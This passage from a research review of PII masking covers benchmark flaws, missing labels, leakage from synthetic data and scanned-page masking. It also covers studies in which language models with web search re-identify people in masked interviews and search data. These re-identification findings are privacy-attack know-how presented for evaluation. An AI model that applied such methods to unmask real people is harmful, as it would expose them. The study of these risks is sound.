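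Many users wouldn't consider these false alarms mistakes. SPY labels only the asker's own details, so masking the name of a patient's sister or doctor lowers the model's precision, even though a clinic might want both names masked. To reach a precision of 0.963, the retrained model must have learned to leave most such names readable. The training that raised the score could therefore expose the sister's name, and a test on SPY can't detect this because her name has no label.

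The rise in recall is better evidence of improvement. OpenAI attributes some of the original misses to SPY's unusual types of account number, and a model that learns to find these protects people better, at least in documents that contain them.

A higher F1 can even coincide with more exposure. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.464 for Privacy Filter on SPY's medical texts and 0.554 on English financial documents from the company Gretel. But the model missed only 18% of the labelled spans in the medical texts, compared with 51% in the financial documents. Many of the financial misses were employer names and descriptions of benefits, which fall outside the model's eight categories.

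Uppala also had much less success with retraining than OpenAI did. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, reached an F1 of only 0.477 on the medical half of SPY after training on all 3,592 available texts. Uppala scores spans and OpenAI scores tokens, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the original Privacy Filter's F1 differs by less than 0.1 between the two tests. Other models may therefore not adapt to SPY as easily as Privacy Filter did.

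Datasets also differ in the types of PII they label. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) lists 54 to 63 types for the AI4Privacy datasets, 29 for Gretel's and more than 55 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII, each with its own naming scheme. A tester has to map these types to the masker's categories. For PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI left out the types that have no counterpart in Privacy Filter, so the 0.960 score excludes identifiers that the model isn't built to find.

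### Missing labels in the test data

OpenAI's staff found that many of Privacy Filter's apparent errors on PII-Masking-300k were errors in the dataset. They first used rules to clean up clear cases, such as a label on the placeholder "no disponible" (Spanish for "not available"). The 0.960 score already reflects this cleanup.

OpenAI then examined every span that the model had marked and the dataset had not. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, classified each one in context as a missing label or as undecided. It found about 10,000 missing labels in 8,000 examples, roughly a sixth of the test set. People checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%, but most of the 10,000 are probably real. Once OpenAI stopped counting these spans as errors, precision rose from 0.940 to 0.968 and F1 from 0.960 to 0.974.

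OpenAI also asked GPT-5.4 to review labelled spans that the model had left unmarked. Human reviewers agreed with only 85% of GPT-5.4's decisions, so OpenAI did not correct any of these labels. If some of them were wrong, the model's true recall is slightly higher than reported.

A more serious problem is identifiers that both the dataset and the model miss. The review couldn't find these because it covered only spans that one of them had marked. Suppose a set of texts contains 120 real identifiers and the dataset labels 100 of them. A model finds 98 of the labelled ones and 14 of the 20 unlabelled ones. Its measured recall is 98/100 = 0.98, and its 14 other finds count as false alarms. Correcting those 14 false alarms raises precision but leaves measured recall at 0.98. The true recall is 112/120 = 0.93, because the model also missed six unlabelled identifiers that the test doesn't count.

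Hsu and Berlin relabelled two complete benchmarks by having GPT-5 Mini apply their written definitions of 12 types of identifier to every text, without reference to any detector's output. The new labels for Nemotron-PII include IP addresses inside URLs, which the original labels omitted and NVIDIA's GLiNER model largely misses. The original test didn't count these misses, so the same predictions had a recall on IP addresses of 0.995 under the original labels and 0.721 under the new ones.

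Relabelling a newer AI4Privacy dataset mostly removed labels. In each of five categories, including passport and card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the texts that were positive under either set of labels were positive only under the original set. One of these texts, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", was originally labelled as containing a passport number. A word naming the type of identifier appeared in 54.2% of the texts that were positive under both sets, but in only 0.24% of those positive only under the original set. The choice of labels changed measured recall by up to 69 percentage points, again with identical predictions.

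The new labels suit a filter that has to classify the numbers it finds, but they are less suited to judging a masker. If YV9022888 is someone's passport number, it identifies that person whether or not the sentence mentions a passport. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed labels and agreed with the new ones in only 68% and 72% of cases. Hsu and Berlin also trained their own detector on labels made in the same way, which gives it an advantage under those labels. It had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in nine under the original ones.

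Simple checks can also find labelling errors. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* describes an audit of the English part of an earlier AI4Privacy dataset, with 385,284 tags in 29,908 texts. Patterns for emails, phone numbers and similar types detected 1,150 labelling failures, more of them in emails than in any other category. That is only 0.3% of the tags, but patterns can't check names, so the true error rate could be much higher. The audit also found 225 different tags, including duplicates such as [TEL] and [TEL_B] and meaningless ones such as [XXXX].

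### Whether real seed records can resurface

Developers often train and test maskers on generated text, because sharing real text full of PII would expose people. The generator usually starts from a seed record, which holds a person's details, and must write a text that includes them. Seed records are used to build a dataset and are different from the seed samples that testers plant. For part of Privacy Filter's training data, OpenAI took identifiers from public datasets, varied their format and inserted them into natural text.

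This method requires little labeling work, since the developer knows which identifiers went in. But some identifiers can go unlabeled, because a language model writing a text around one person's details may add a colleague's name or a street that nobody recorded. OpenAI's automatic checks discarded texts with such extra identifiers.

If the seed records are fictional, it doesn't matter that their details appear in the generated text. But a hospital or bank might generate text from real records and then treat it as artificial, and whether the real details survive depends on the generation method.

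Plain paraphrasing can leave the identifiers in a record intact. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a fictional patient. A model instructed to paraphrase the record and preserve every medical fact kept the patient's name, date of birth and full address. When instructed to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible fictional one, it changed all three.

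Instructions to remove PII don't always work. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) randomly split several datasets in half, generated synthetic text from one half and held back the other. They then searched the text for identifiers that belonged to only one record in the whole dataset. The generator never received the held-back records, so a match with one of them must be a coincidence or come from something the model learned elsewhere. They call such a match a phantom disclosure.

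In one test, a small model, Gemma 3 1B, was trained on half of a dataset of financial documents with fictitious PII and then generated 100,000 new documents. These contained 763 matches with identifiers in the dataset, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-back half. The model had not seen the held-back half, so those 271 matches were coincidences. Since the halves were about the same size, roughly 271 of the training matches were probably coincidences as well. That leaves about 220 identifiers, less than a third of the total, that the model reproduced because it had trained on them.

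In another test, Gemini 3 Flash was told to rewrite records without PII. On the Postings dataset, 116 of the 121 matches came from records it had rewritten and only five from the held-back half, so nearly all the matches were real leaks. They made up less than 1% of the unique identifiers in the rewritten half. On the financial documents the split was 17 to 14, which is no evidence of a leak. Amin and colleagues used Google's PII detector to find the identifiers, so the counts leave out any it missed.

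Gemma was also trained with DP-SGD, which limits how much any single record can affect the model and adds random noise. The financial documents it then produced contained 15 matches with the training half and 11 with the held-back half, a difference consistent with chance.

A count of identifiers in synthetic text is hard to interpret without a held-back half of the data for comparison. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports detectable PII in 0.5% to 1.2% of generated samples and acknowledges that not all of it is real leakage. The model may have invented some of the names and numbers.

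Synthetic text can also reveal that someone's record was in the original data, even if it copies no identifier. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) gave each test passage a 50% chance of being added to a set of film reviews or news stories, and repeated the included passages 12 times. They then trained a model on each set and had it write new reviews or stories. An attacker who had only this synthetic text scored how likely each passage was to have been included. An included passage scored higher than an excluded one up to 74% of the time for reviews and 68% for news, compared with 50% for guessing.

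Almost none of this came from copying. Even with 16 repetitions, eight-word sequences from a passage hardly ever appeared in the synthetic text, whether or not the model had trained on that passage. The clues were slight changes in word combinations. Very unusual passages left the fewest traces, which suggests that a random-looking account number is less likely to resurface than an ordinary sentence, but Meeus and colleagues didn't test identifiers separately. An attacker with access to the model itself could also identify almost perfectly which passages it had trained on.

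A missed identifier can cause a seed record to leak. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) describes a method that gives a language model three real documents as examples and blocks it from writing the private values in them. Human annotators or a masking system list the values to block. If a masker misses a surname, the model can still write it in text that readers will assume is fictional.

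### From recall to leaking documents

Even with perfect labels, recall is measured per identifier, while people usually release whole documents. A document leaks if the masker misses even one of its identifiers. Suppose the masker finds each identifier with probability r, independently of the others. It then finds all n identifiers in a document with probability rⁿ, so the document leaks with probability 1 − rⁿ.

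With a recall of 0.95 and ten identifiers, 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so 40% of documents leak. The table gives the share for other values.

| Recall | 5 identifiers | 10 identifiers | 24 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 41% | 65% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 40% | 71% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 18% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

This formula doesn't include precision, so two maskers with the same F1 can leak at very different rates. Systems A and B in the first section's example both had an F1 of 0.75, with recalls of 0.90 and 0.60. If every document had ten identifiers, A would leak at least one in 65% of documents and B in more than 99%. An average recall can also hide a type or form of identifier that a masker nearly always misses, as REDACT's results on partial mentions show.

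The formula also gives the recall needed to reach a target. Scanned pages in the LeakageBench benchmark contain an average of 8.63 identifiers (names, contact details and reference numbers). For 99% of such pages to have no missed identifiers, r⁸·⁶³ must be at least 0.99. Recall must therefore be at least 0.99^(1/8.63), or about 0.9988, which is one miss in roughly 860 identifiers.

Real misses aren't independent, and not only because names recur. A masker that does badly in Turkish will miss many identifiers in the same Turkish letter. To see the effect, take 1,000 documents with ten identifiers each and a recall of 0.95, so that the masker misses 500 of the 10,000 identifiers:

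- If no two misses fall in the same document, 500 documents leak, or 50%.
- If the misses are independent, about 400 leak, or 40%.
- If the masker misses everything in 50 documents and nothing in the rest, only 50 leak, or 5%.

For the same average recall, fewer documents leak when missed identifiers cluster in certain documents, but each leaking document exposes more of them. The 40% figure is therefore useful as a warning but does not predict the actual share of documents that will leak, so testers need to count leaking documents directly, as Beskorovainyi did.

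### Masking scanned pages

Scans are harder to mask than plain text because the system has to read the page and then cover the right part of the image. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tests masking on 500 page images from public business documents. A set of 222 is mostly advertising invoices, another 165 are emails, letters and similar papers from US regulatory filings, and the remaining 113 come from an archive of industry documents.

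The researchers drew boxes around 11,954 identifiers. More than half are dates, which matter less on a business invoice, so the researchers also report results for 4,315 "critical" identifiers: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, and reference numbers that someone could look up, such as customer IDs and invoice numbers. Two of the researchers did the labelling and agreed closely on the 50 pages they both labelled.

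They tested 14 configurations. Nine use optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the words and their positions, run a text masker on the words, and draw boxes around whatever it marks. The other five give the image to a model that can read images and ask it for the boxes. A page counts as leaking if any critical identifier on it lacks a closely matching box with the correct type. The table shows seven of the configurations. F1 measures how well the boxes match the identifiers, whatever their type, and the last column uses a looser standard for the boxes.

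| System | F1, boxes | Pages leaking | Pages leaking, looser boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.304 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 0.288 | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 0.249 | 96.8% | 77.5% |
| Privacy Filter | 0.164 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Presidio | 0.137 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.090 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Google DLP | 0.076 | 100% | 97.6% |

The best configurations, Amazon Comprehend and GPT-5.5 with a tool for cropping and enlarging the page, both leaked on 96.8% of pages. The tool nearly tripled GPT-5.5's F1 but lowered its page leakage by only about two percentage points. Even Amazon's service missed an average of 5.3 critical identifiers on each page that leaked, so most pages weren't close to safe by this standard.

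### Reading, label set, detection and box placement

OCR errors limit what a text masker can find. Amazon's OCR service failed to recover 14.6% of the critical identifiers, and the open-source program Tesseract, which Presidio used, failed on 17.9%. Even with Amazon's OCR, a perfect masker would have a recall of only about 0.85. At 8.63 identifiers per page, the formula above predicts that it would leak on about three-quarters of pages.

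Tools also miss identifiers they have no label for. Presidio, Amazon Comprehend and Google DLP have labels for names, addresses, emails and phone numbers but not for the benchmark's reference numbers, and Privacy Filter covers only one of the 13 types. Missing labels aren't the main problem, because reference numbers make up only an eighth of the critical identifiers. Even when the researchers counted only names and contact details, Amazon Comprehend leaked on 90.8% of the pages that contained them. Three GLiNER models leaked reference numbers on about 97% of the pages that contained them, even though the models had labels for every type.

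Vijaya Kumar and colleagues separated the remaining causes by ignoring type errors and examining each critical identifier that still lacked a matching box. The table shows the share of each system's leaks due to each cause.

| System | OCR failed | No box on the identifier | Box placed badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 20.3% | 23.0% | 56.5% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 18.2% | 22.7% | 59.0% |
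| Presidio | 21.4% | 21.8% | 56.8% |
| Privacy Filter | 18.9% | 44.4% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | not applicable | 0.9% | 98.9% |

Privacy Filter's high share of missing boxes may be partly due to how the test ran it. Its pipeline produced no usable output on 19% of pages, and the researchers scored those pages as if it had found nothing. For most of the other systems, the largest cause of failures was a box that touched the identifier but didn't match it closely enough.

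### How much is still readable

The researchers compared boxes by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. The result had to be at least 0.75, or 0.50 under the looser standard. This works well for testing whether a system can locate text precisely, but it often doesn't show whether anyone can still read the text.

Suppose a name fills a box of 100 by 20 pixels, and the system draws one of 110 by 26 pixels centred on it. The name is completely hidden, but the boxes share 2,000 pixels of a combined area of 2,860, so the score is 0.70 and the name counts as leaked. A system that covers a three-line address and the phone number below it with one large box could get no credit for the phone number, although nobody could read the number.

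The score can also overstate protection. If a box covers only the first 80 pixels of a 100-pixel phone number, the score is 0.80 and the number counts as protected, although its last two digits are still visible.

Requiring the correct type also makes the results look worse, since a black box hides a customer ID even if the system calls it an invoice number. When Vijaya Kumar and colleagues ignored the type, page leakage ranged from 94.5% to 100%, compared with 96.8% to 100% when the type had to be correct. Loosening the standard for boxes had a larger effect, at least for GPT-5.5 with tools, whose leakage fell to 77.5%.

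The true figure for that system could be far lower still. Of the 2,549 critical identifiers it failed to match, only 0.9%, or about 23, had no box touching them. If every box that touched an identifier hid it completely, at most 23 pages would leak, which is about 5% of the set. That assumption is too generous, because a box can cover only the first letter of a name, or cover the line above and barely overlap the name. The published results don't show how many of the badly placed boxes left something readable, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% of pages to well over 90%. Even under the generous assumption, recall would be only 0.995, short of the 0.9988 needed to keep 99% of such pages clean.

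## Identifying people after their names and numbers are removed

Indirect identifiers left in a text can reveal who someone is even when the masker has hidden everything it was meant to hide. The masker has worked as intended in such cases, but the text is still not anonymous.

### How a few details single someone out

Suppose a masked medical letter describes a nurse who was born on 14 March 1981 and lives in a town of 40,000 people, in a country of 60 million. The table shows roughly how many people would match these details by chance, assuming that ages are spread evenly over 80 years and one person in 100 is a nurse.

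| Details known | People who fit |
|---|---|
| none | 60,000,000 |
| birth date | about 2,050 |
| birth date and town | about 1.4 |
| birth date, town and job | about 0.014 |

The last figure means the chance that anyone else in the town fits the letter is only about 1%. If the masker left only the year of birth, about 500 residents would fit, and five of them would be nurses. One more detail, such as a set of twins, would probably reduce the five to one.

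Multiplying like this works only if the details are unrelated, which they often aren't. Krčo and colleagues point out that a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one, because fewer people fit the first description.

To name the only nurse who fits the description, someone must already know these details about the nurse or find them in another source, such as a hospital's staff page. The legal test of anonymity depends largely on how likely that is.

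### The legal test of anonymity

Under the GDPR, data about a person is anonymous if nobody can identify that person by means "reasonably likely" to be used. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidance on this test for public consultation, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. If many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, that combination identifies the person.

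For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. A method of identification doesn't count if it is impossible, takes a disproportionate amount of time, money or labour, or is effectively prohibited by law. A ban in a contract isn't enough by itself. The European Data Protection Board also warns against assuming that nobody will want to try, and expects AI agents to make identification easier, so data that is anonymous today may not stay so.

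Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. The same patient records can be personal data for the hospital that wrote them and anonymous for a research institute that has no realistic way to identify the patients.

To test whether data is anonymous, the guidelines set three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person.
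- No Linkage: in the summary by the law firm William Fry, nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something about an identifiable person that could affect them and that general knowledge wouldn't reveal.

The third criterion is the least intuitive. Someone who reads "Green is a popular colour" might guess that Connor likes green, but the guess comes from a fact about people in general, so the sentence isn't personal data about Connor. By contrast, a location track that shows someone at one house every night and at one office every working day reveals where that person lives and works, even without a name.

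Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, it needs further analysis but may still be anonymous. Free text usually fails the first, because two medical letters or interviews rarely contain exactly the same details. The result then depends on whether someone could realistically connect the unique record to a person.

A dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for each person in it. If the chance is higher for some people and the holder can't treat their records separately, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset.

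### RAT-Bench

Recall is a poor measure of this kind of risk because it counts a missed gender and a missed birth date as equal errors. Krčo and colleagues designed RAT-Bench to estimate the risk directly. They took real people's records from a US Census Bureau survey and used nine indirect identifiers: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The survey gives ages but not birth dates, so the researchers made up the day and month of birth.

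For each profile, they chose five of the nine details at random. They kept a record only if those five details gave at least a 90% chance of identifying the right person in the US population. They then added one invented direct identifier, which could be a name, Social Security number, card number, phone number, street address or email address.

GPT-4.1 turned 100 of these profiles into transcripts of medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations, at three levels of difficulty. Each detail appears in its standard form at the first level, in a non-standard form such as slang, odd formatting or partial disguise at the second, and only by implication at the third. The third level has no direct identifiers, because it isn't realistic to hint at a phone number in conversation.

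After each tool had masked the texts, GPT-4.1 acted as the attacker and guessed each person's details from the remaining text. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 guessed a direct identifier correctly. Otherwise, the researchers took the indirect identifiers it guessed correctly and calculated the chance that someone in the US who fits them is the right person. If that chance was above one in five, the person also counted as re-identified. The cutoff follows a common rule for releasing data, that at least five people should share any combination of details.

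The table shows the percentage of people re-identified for seven of the 12 tools. Anthropic's prompt is a published instruction for removing PII with a language model.

| Tool | Standard forms | Non-standard forms | Implied details |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure (Microsoft's cloud service) | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Scrubadub | 37 | 89 | 29 |
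| Textwash | 39 | 55 | 32 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's prompt | 48 | 64 | 33 |
| GLiNER | 67 | 71 | 28 |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

The first two columns mostly reflect different failures. With standard forms, the tools removed most of the direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. With non-standard forms, the risk for the NER-based tools came mainly from direct identifiers they had failed to mask. Azure had the lowest average risk, but partly because it removed a lot of harmless text.

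Language models had little overall advantage in Krčo and colleagues' results, although the paper describes them as more robust to non-standard forms. The average rate rose from 41% to 68% for the six NER-based tools and from 38% to 67% for the five prompted language models. The language models were better at removing disguised direct identifiers but left in enough other details to lose most of that advantage.

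Masking made little difference to implied details, which the attacker guessed correctly 28% of the time on average, against 32% for unmasked text. With two tools the rate was above 32%, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise in the attacker's guesses. The low rates don't show that the text is safe, because GPT-4.1 often failed to understand hints that a better attacker might understand. The researchers also tried newer GPT models, but models such as GPT-5 often refused to guess.

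The risk of re-identification also rises with the number of indirect identifiers. In a separate test on text with no direct identifiers, the re-identification rate with Presidio reached 60% when the text contained all nine indirect identifiers.

On 50 profiles with standard forms, the re-identification rate after masking with Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. The researchers attribute the gap to weaker named-entity recognition models for Spanish and Chinese. Across the three languages, the rate was between 14% and 16% with Azure and between 24% and 26% with GPT-4.1.

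The most effective method was an iterative anonymiser, in which one model tries to guess personal details from the text, another rewrites the text to prevent those guesses, and the process repeats. Its results depend heavily on the list of details it has to protect:

| List given to the anonymiser | Standard forms | Non-standard forms | Implied details |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 15 types in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
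| those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| a random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's standard types | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The last two rows are probably closer to ordinary use, because someone preparing real interviews can't know in advance which details will identify each person. The first two may also overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4.1 both guided the rewriting and acted as the attacker in the final test. Adding all 15 types to Anthropic's prompt, a much easier change, cut GPT-4.1's rate on standard forms to 14% but had little effect on the other two levels.

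These figures are not rates for the general population. The researchers deliberately chose people who were nearly unique, to give every tool a hard test, and most people's texts won't contain five details that single them out. The attacker also didn't find anyone. RAT-Bench counts a person as re-identified when the remaining details would single them out with enough certainty, but an intruder would still need a source that connects those details to a name.

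### A test on Google search data

Search histories can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with pseudonyms in place of their user names. Journalists identified one of the users from her searches.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how. Alphabet must remove account, device and IP identifiers and keep only the day of each search. It must drop any query containing a name or other entity unless more than 50 signed-in users searched for it in the previous 13 months. It can give a user's location only as a region or country, and it must split search histories into fragments of at most three related queries. Recipients must accept audits and a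 ban on re-identification.

d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, tested whether a determined outsider could still identify people in this data. A team of six spent three weeks in October and November 2026 on searches from six countries. They mostly started from named people in the public programmes of conferences and other events, then used language models to look for searches that those people might have made. Google staff checked the proposed matches against the accounts behind the searches.

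The team targeted 98,501 people and proposed a match for 1,972 of them. Google confirmed 93 matches, or 0.094% of the people targeted. It found 1,118 to be wrong and couldn't confirm or rule out the other 761, often because the user hadn't signed in. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work, or roughly €105 at average EU labour costs, not counting the language models or Google's checks. The researchers conclude that this cost is too low to deter a motivated intruder.

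Uncertainty may be a better protection than cost. Of the matches Google could check at all, only 5.7% were correct, and a real intruder wouldn't have Google's records to find out which. That uncertainty matters under the EDPB's draft. In its example, a method correctly works out one employee's salary but can't show whose it is, and the board doesn't count that as identification.

### Where the 0.47% threshold comes from

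To judge whether 0.094% is insignificant, d'Entremont and colleagues set a threshold before the test. They started from an overall risk of 5%, the strictest limit they found in standards for data that isn't released publicly. That limit assumes perfect data and perfect verification, but they assumed that each of the two details needed for a match has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both are right about 90% of the time. They also assumed, based on an earlier review, that intruders can verify only 23% of suspected matches. Multiplying 5% by 0.90 and 0.23 gives a threshold of about 1%.

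An intruder also has to get the data and decide to attack it. The researchers assumed a 30% chance that a recipient tries to identify people and a 12.6% chance of a data breach, a figure from US healthcare. If an attack would re-identify a share V of people, the overall risk is

1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V).

This stays within 1% as long as V is no more than 2.35%. Finally, they allowed for five teams attacking the data independently, which leaves about 0.47% for each team.

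The measured 0.094% is a fifth of that threshold, so small changes to the assumptions don't alter the conclusion. Raising the chance of a deliberate attack from 30% to 50% lowers the threshold only to 0.32%. The researchers estimate that it would take about 25 teams to bring the threshold down to the measured rate. But if all the unclear matches were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, well above the threshold. One region, around Mechelen in Belgium, also exceeded it at 0.671%, but that rate reflects a single person, the only confirmed match in Belgium.

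Even a rate below the threshold doesn't make the dataset anonymous. Some people may be much easier to identify than the average, while the EDPB's draft requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone. The Commission's rules are also meant to anonymise only the people who search, not the people they search for. A search for a neighbour's name and illness could therefore stay in the data if the name is common enough. The Commission accepts that this means the GDPR still applies to the dataset.

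### How good the name detector has to be

The 0.094% figure largely leaves out identifying people by names that Alphabet's detectors missed. d'Entremont and colleagues assumed that the detectors' recall was high enough and calculated how high it would need to be. They didn't know the actual recall and didn't systematically search for the detectors' mistakes.

They considered a query with a single direct identifier, such as a rare name. If the detector misses the name, the query stays in the dataset, and the researchers treat the person as re-identified. V is then the share of names missed, or 1 − recall. The required recall depends on which of the earlier assumptions apply:

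| Assumptions | Largest acceptable V | Required recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% overall risk, counting the safeguards | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| 5% overall risk, ignoring the safeguards | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1% overall risk, counting the safeguards | 0.0235 | 0.976 |

The researchers consider 0.88 achievable with current tools and 0.976 harder to reach in practice. The case for 0.976 is weak. They lowered the limit from 5% to 1% because data errors and failed checks would prevent an intruder from confirming most matches, but they compare that lower limit with every missed name, including those an intruder couldn't confirm. Discounting the missed names in the same way would bring the requirement back to 0.88.

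A recall of 0.88 may still be too low for a dataset this large. The data for 30 countries contained about 58 billion records in August 2026 alone. If one record in 1,000 originally contained a rare name (an invented figure), a recall of 0.88 would leave about seven million of those names readable, and a recall of 0.976 would leave about 1.4 million. The calculation assumes one identifier per query, so queries with several would need a higher recall.

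Alphabet funded the study, provided the data and checked the matches, but the researchers state that it had no other role in the design or analysis. Alphabet has an interest in the outcome because the data goes to its competitors. It had reported that its own testers identified several people in less than two hours under an earlier draft of the rules. Evidence of high risk would probably suit Alphabet better than the low rate the researchers found, so its funding is no obvious reason to distrust that rate. But nobody outside the company could check its decisions on individual matches, including the 761 it left unclear.

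### Identification by language models with web search

Other studies from 2026 found much higher rates in longer texts. Several used the same 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, which Anthropic published in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases was enough to identify the scientist.

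In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection and misidentified two others. They had to judge the matches by hand because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names.

Lermen and colleagues also ran a test on 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, a language model with web search correctly named 226 of them (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers caution that these people were easier to identify than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to stay anonymous.

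In two further experiments, the amount of text affected identification more than the number of candidates did. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, keeping 90% of the proposed matches correct, the share of profiles matched fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000. Among people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, the share matched rose from 3.1% for those who mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more.

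Language models do better than older methods designed to identify people in anonymous data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings from Netflix. When given the least information about each person, AI agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether masking prevents re-identification. They generated 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew the right answers, and removed direct identifiers. The five best model configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers then used Presidio to mask 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. Average accuracy across 12 configurations fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and for 85.3% of the interviews, at least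 one configuration still identified the person.

Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters, because little was left for it to find. Ordinary wording, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period, identified people. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy to 34.2%, but it made the interviews less truthful. The 85.3% applies only to people a model had already identified, so it isn't the share of all interviews that remain identifiable after masking.

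The share of people identified depended heavily on the attacking model. On the same 143 interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 42% of people, while GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting identified 95%. RAT-Bench used GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family as GPT-4.1 Mini, so its results may understate what current models can infer. Switching off web search isn't a complete defence, because three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the 822 people using only what they had learned in training.

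### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the main results.

| Study | People tested | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 forum members with public LinkedIn links | correct name | 67% |
| Wen and Li | 822 people with public web pages, in synthetic interviews | correct name | 47–48% for the best models |
| Krčo and colleagues | 100 nearly unique profiles, standard forms | a direct identifier, or a chance above one in five | 44% on average |
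| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | match judged correct by hand | 27% |
| Wen and Li | all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection | match that passed several checks | 3.4% |
| d'Entremont and colleagues | 98,501 people, mostly from public events | match confirmed by Google | 0.094% |

Much of the difference comes from which interviews are counted. Lermen and colleagues identified nine scientists, which is 27% of the 33 they tried to identify but only 7% of the 125 in the collection. Wen and Li found 43 matches among all 1,250 interviews, most of which were with people in other jobs. An interview about a published research project is far easier to trace than one about routine office work.

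The amount of text also varies. Each of Wen and Li's interviews contains roughly 800 words by one person, who gives a consistent account of their work. Google's data contains fragments of at most three queries each, and a query about an illness may concern the searcher, a relative or a news story.

The task was also harder in the Google test. Lermen and colleagues started with a text by one person and looked for that person's name. The Google team started with a name and had to find a few fragments among billions of records, without knowing whether the person's searches were in the data. The team also couldn't use private knowledge of friends or colleagues, which might have made some people much easier to recognise. But most of their targets had detailed public profiles, so the identification rate for people with little online presence could be even lower.

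The low rate for search fragments is therefore a poor guide to the risk of publishing masked interviews, and the 3.4% is a better one. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset isn't anonymous if a method reliably identifies one person in it, so if even a few of Wen and Li's 43 matches are correct, Anthropic's collection as a whole isn't anonymous.

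## Missed identifiers in training data and deployed models

An identifier that a masker misses can end up in a chatbot's answer only if someone puts the text into a training corpus, the model learns the identifier well enough to reproduce it, a user's prompt brings it out, and no filter stops it. Most missed identifiers probably never reach an answer, but anyone with a copy of the corpus can read them directly.

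Copying also makes missed identifiers hard to correct. The tutoring platform that Zhou and colleagues studied had missed about one name in nine, and a developer who trained on its transcripts before the repair would have trained on those names too. Web text is copied more widely. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose developers took German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from FineWeb-2, a public collection of about five billion web documents. People who find their details in FineWeb-2 can request removal through a form, but this can change only later versions of the collection, not the copies that others have already downloaded or the models they have trained.

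For this reason, BigCode, the project behind the StarCoder models, masked its data before training. It also let people request the removal of their personal data from The Stack, its source code dataset. But *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes removing specific information from a trained model's weights as an open technical problem.

### What large corpora mask

Developers of large corpora mask very different types of PII, and some mask very little.

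| Corpus | Types masked |
|---|---|
| StarCoder 2: source code, issues, pull requests and Stack Overflow | names, emails, keys, passwords, IP addresses, usernames |
| StarCoder 2: web pages about mathematics, software documentation | names, emails, keys |
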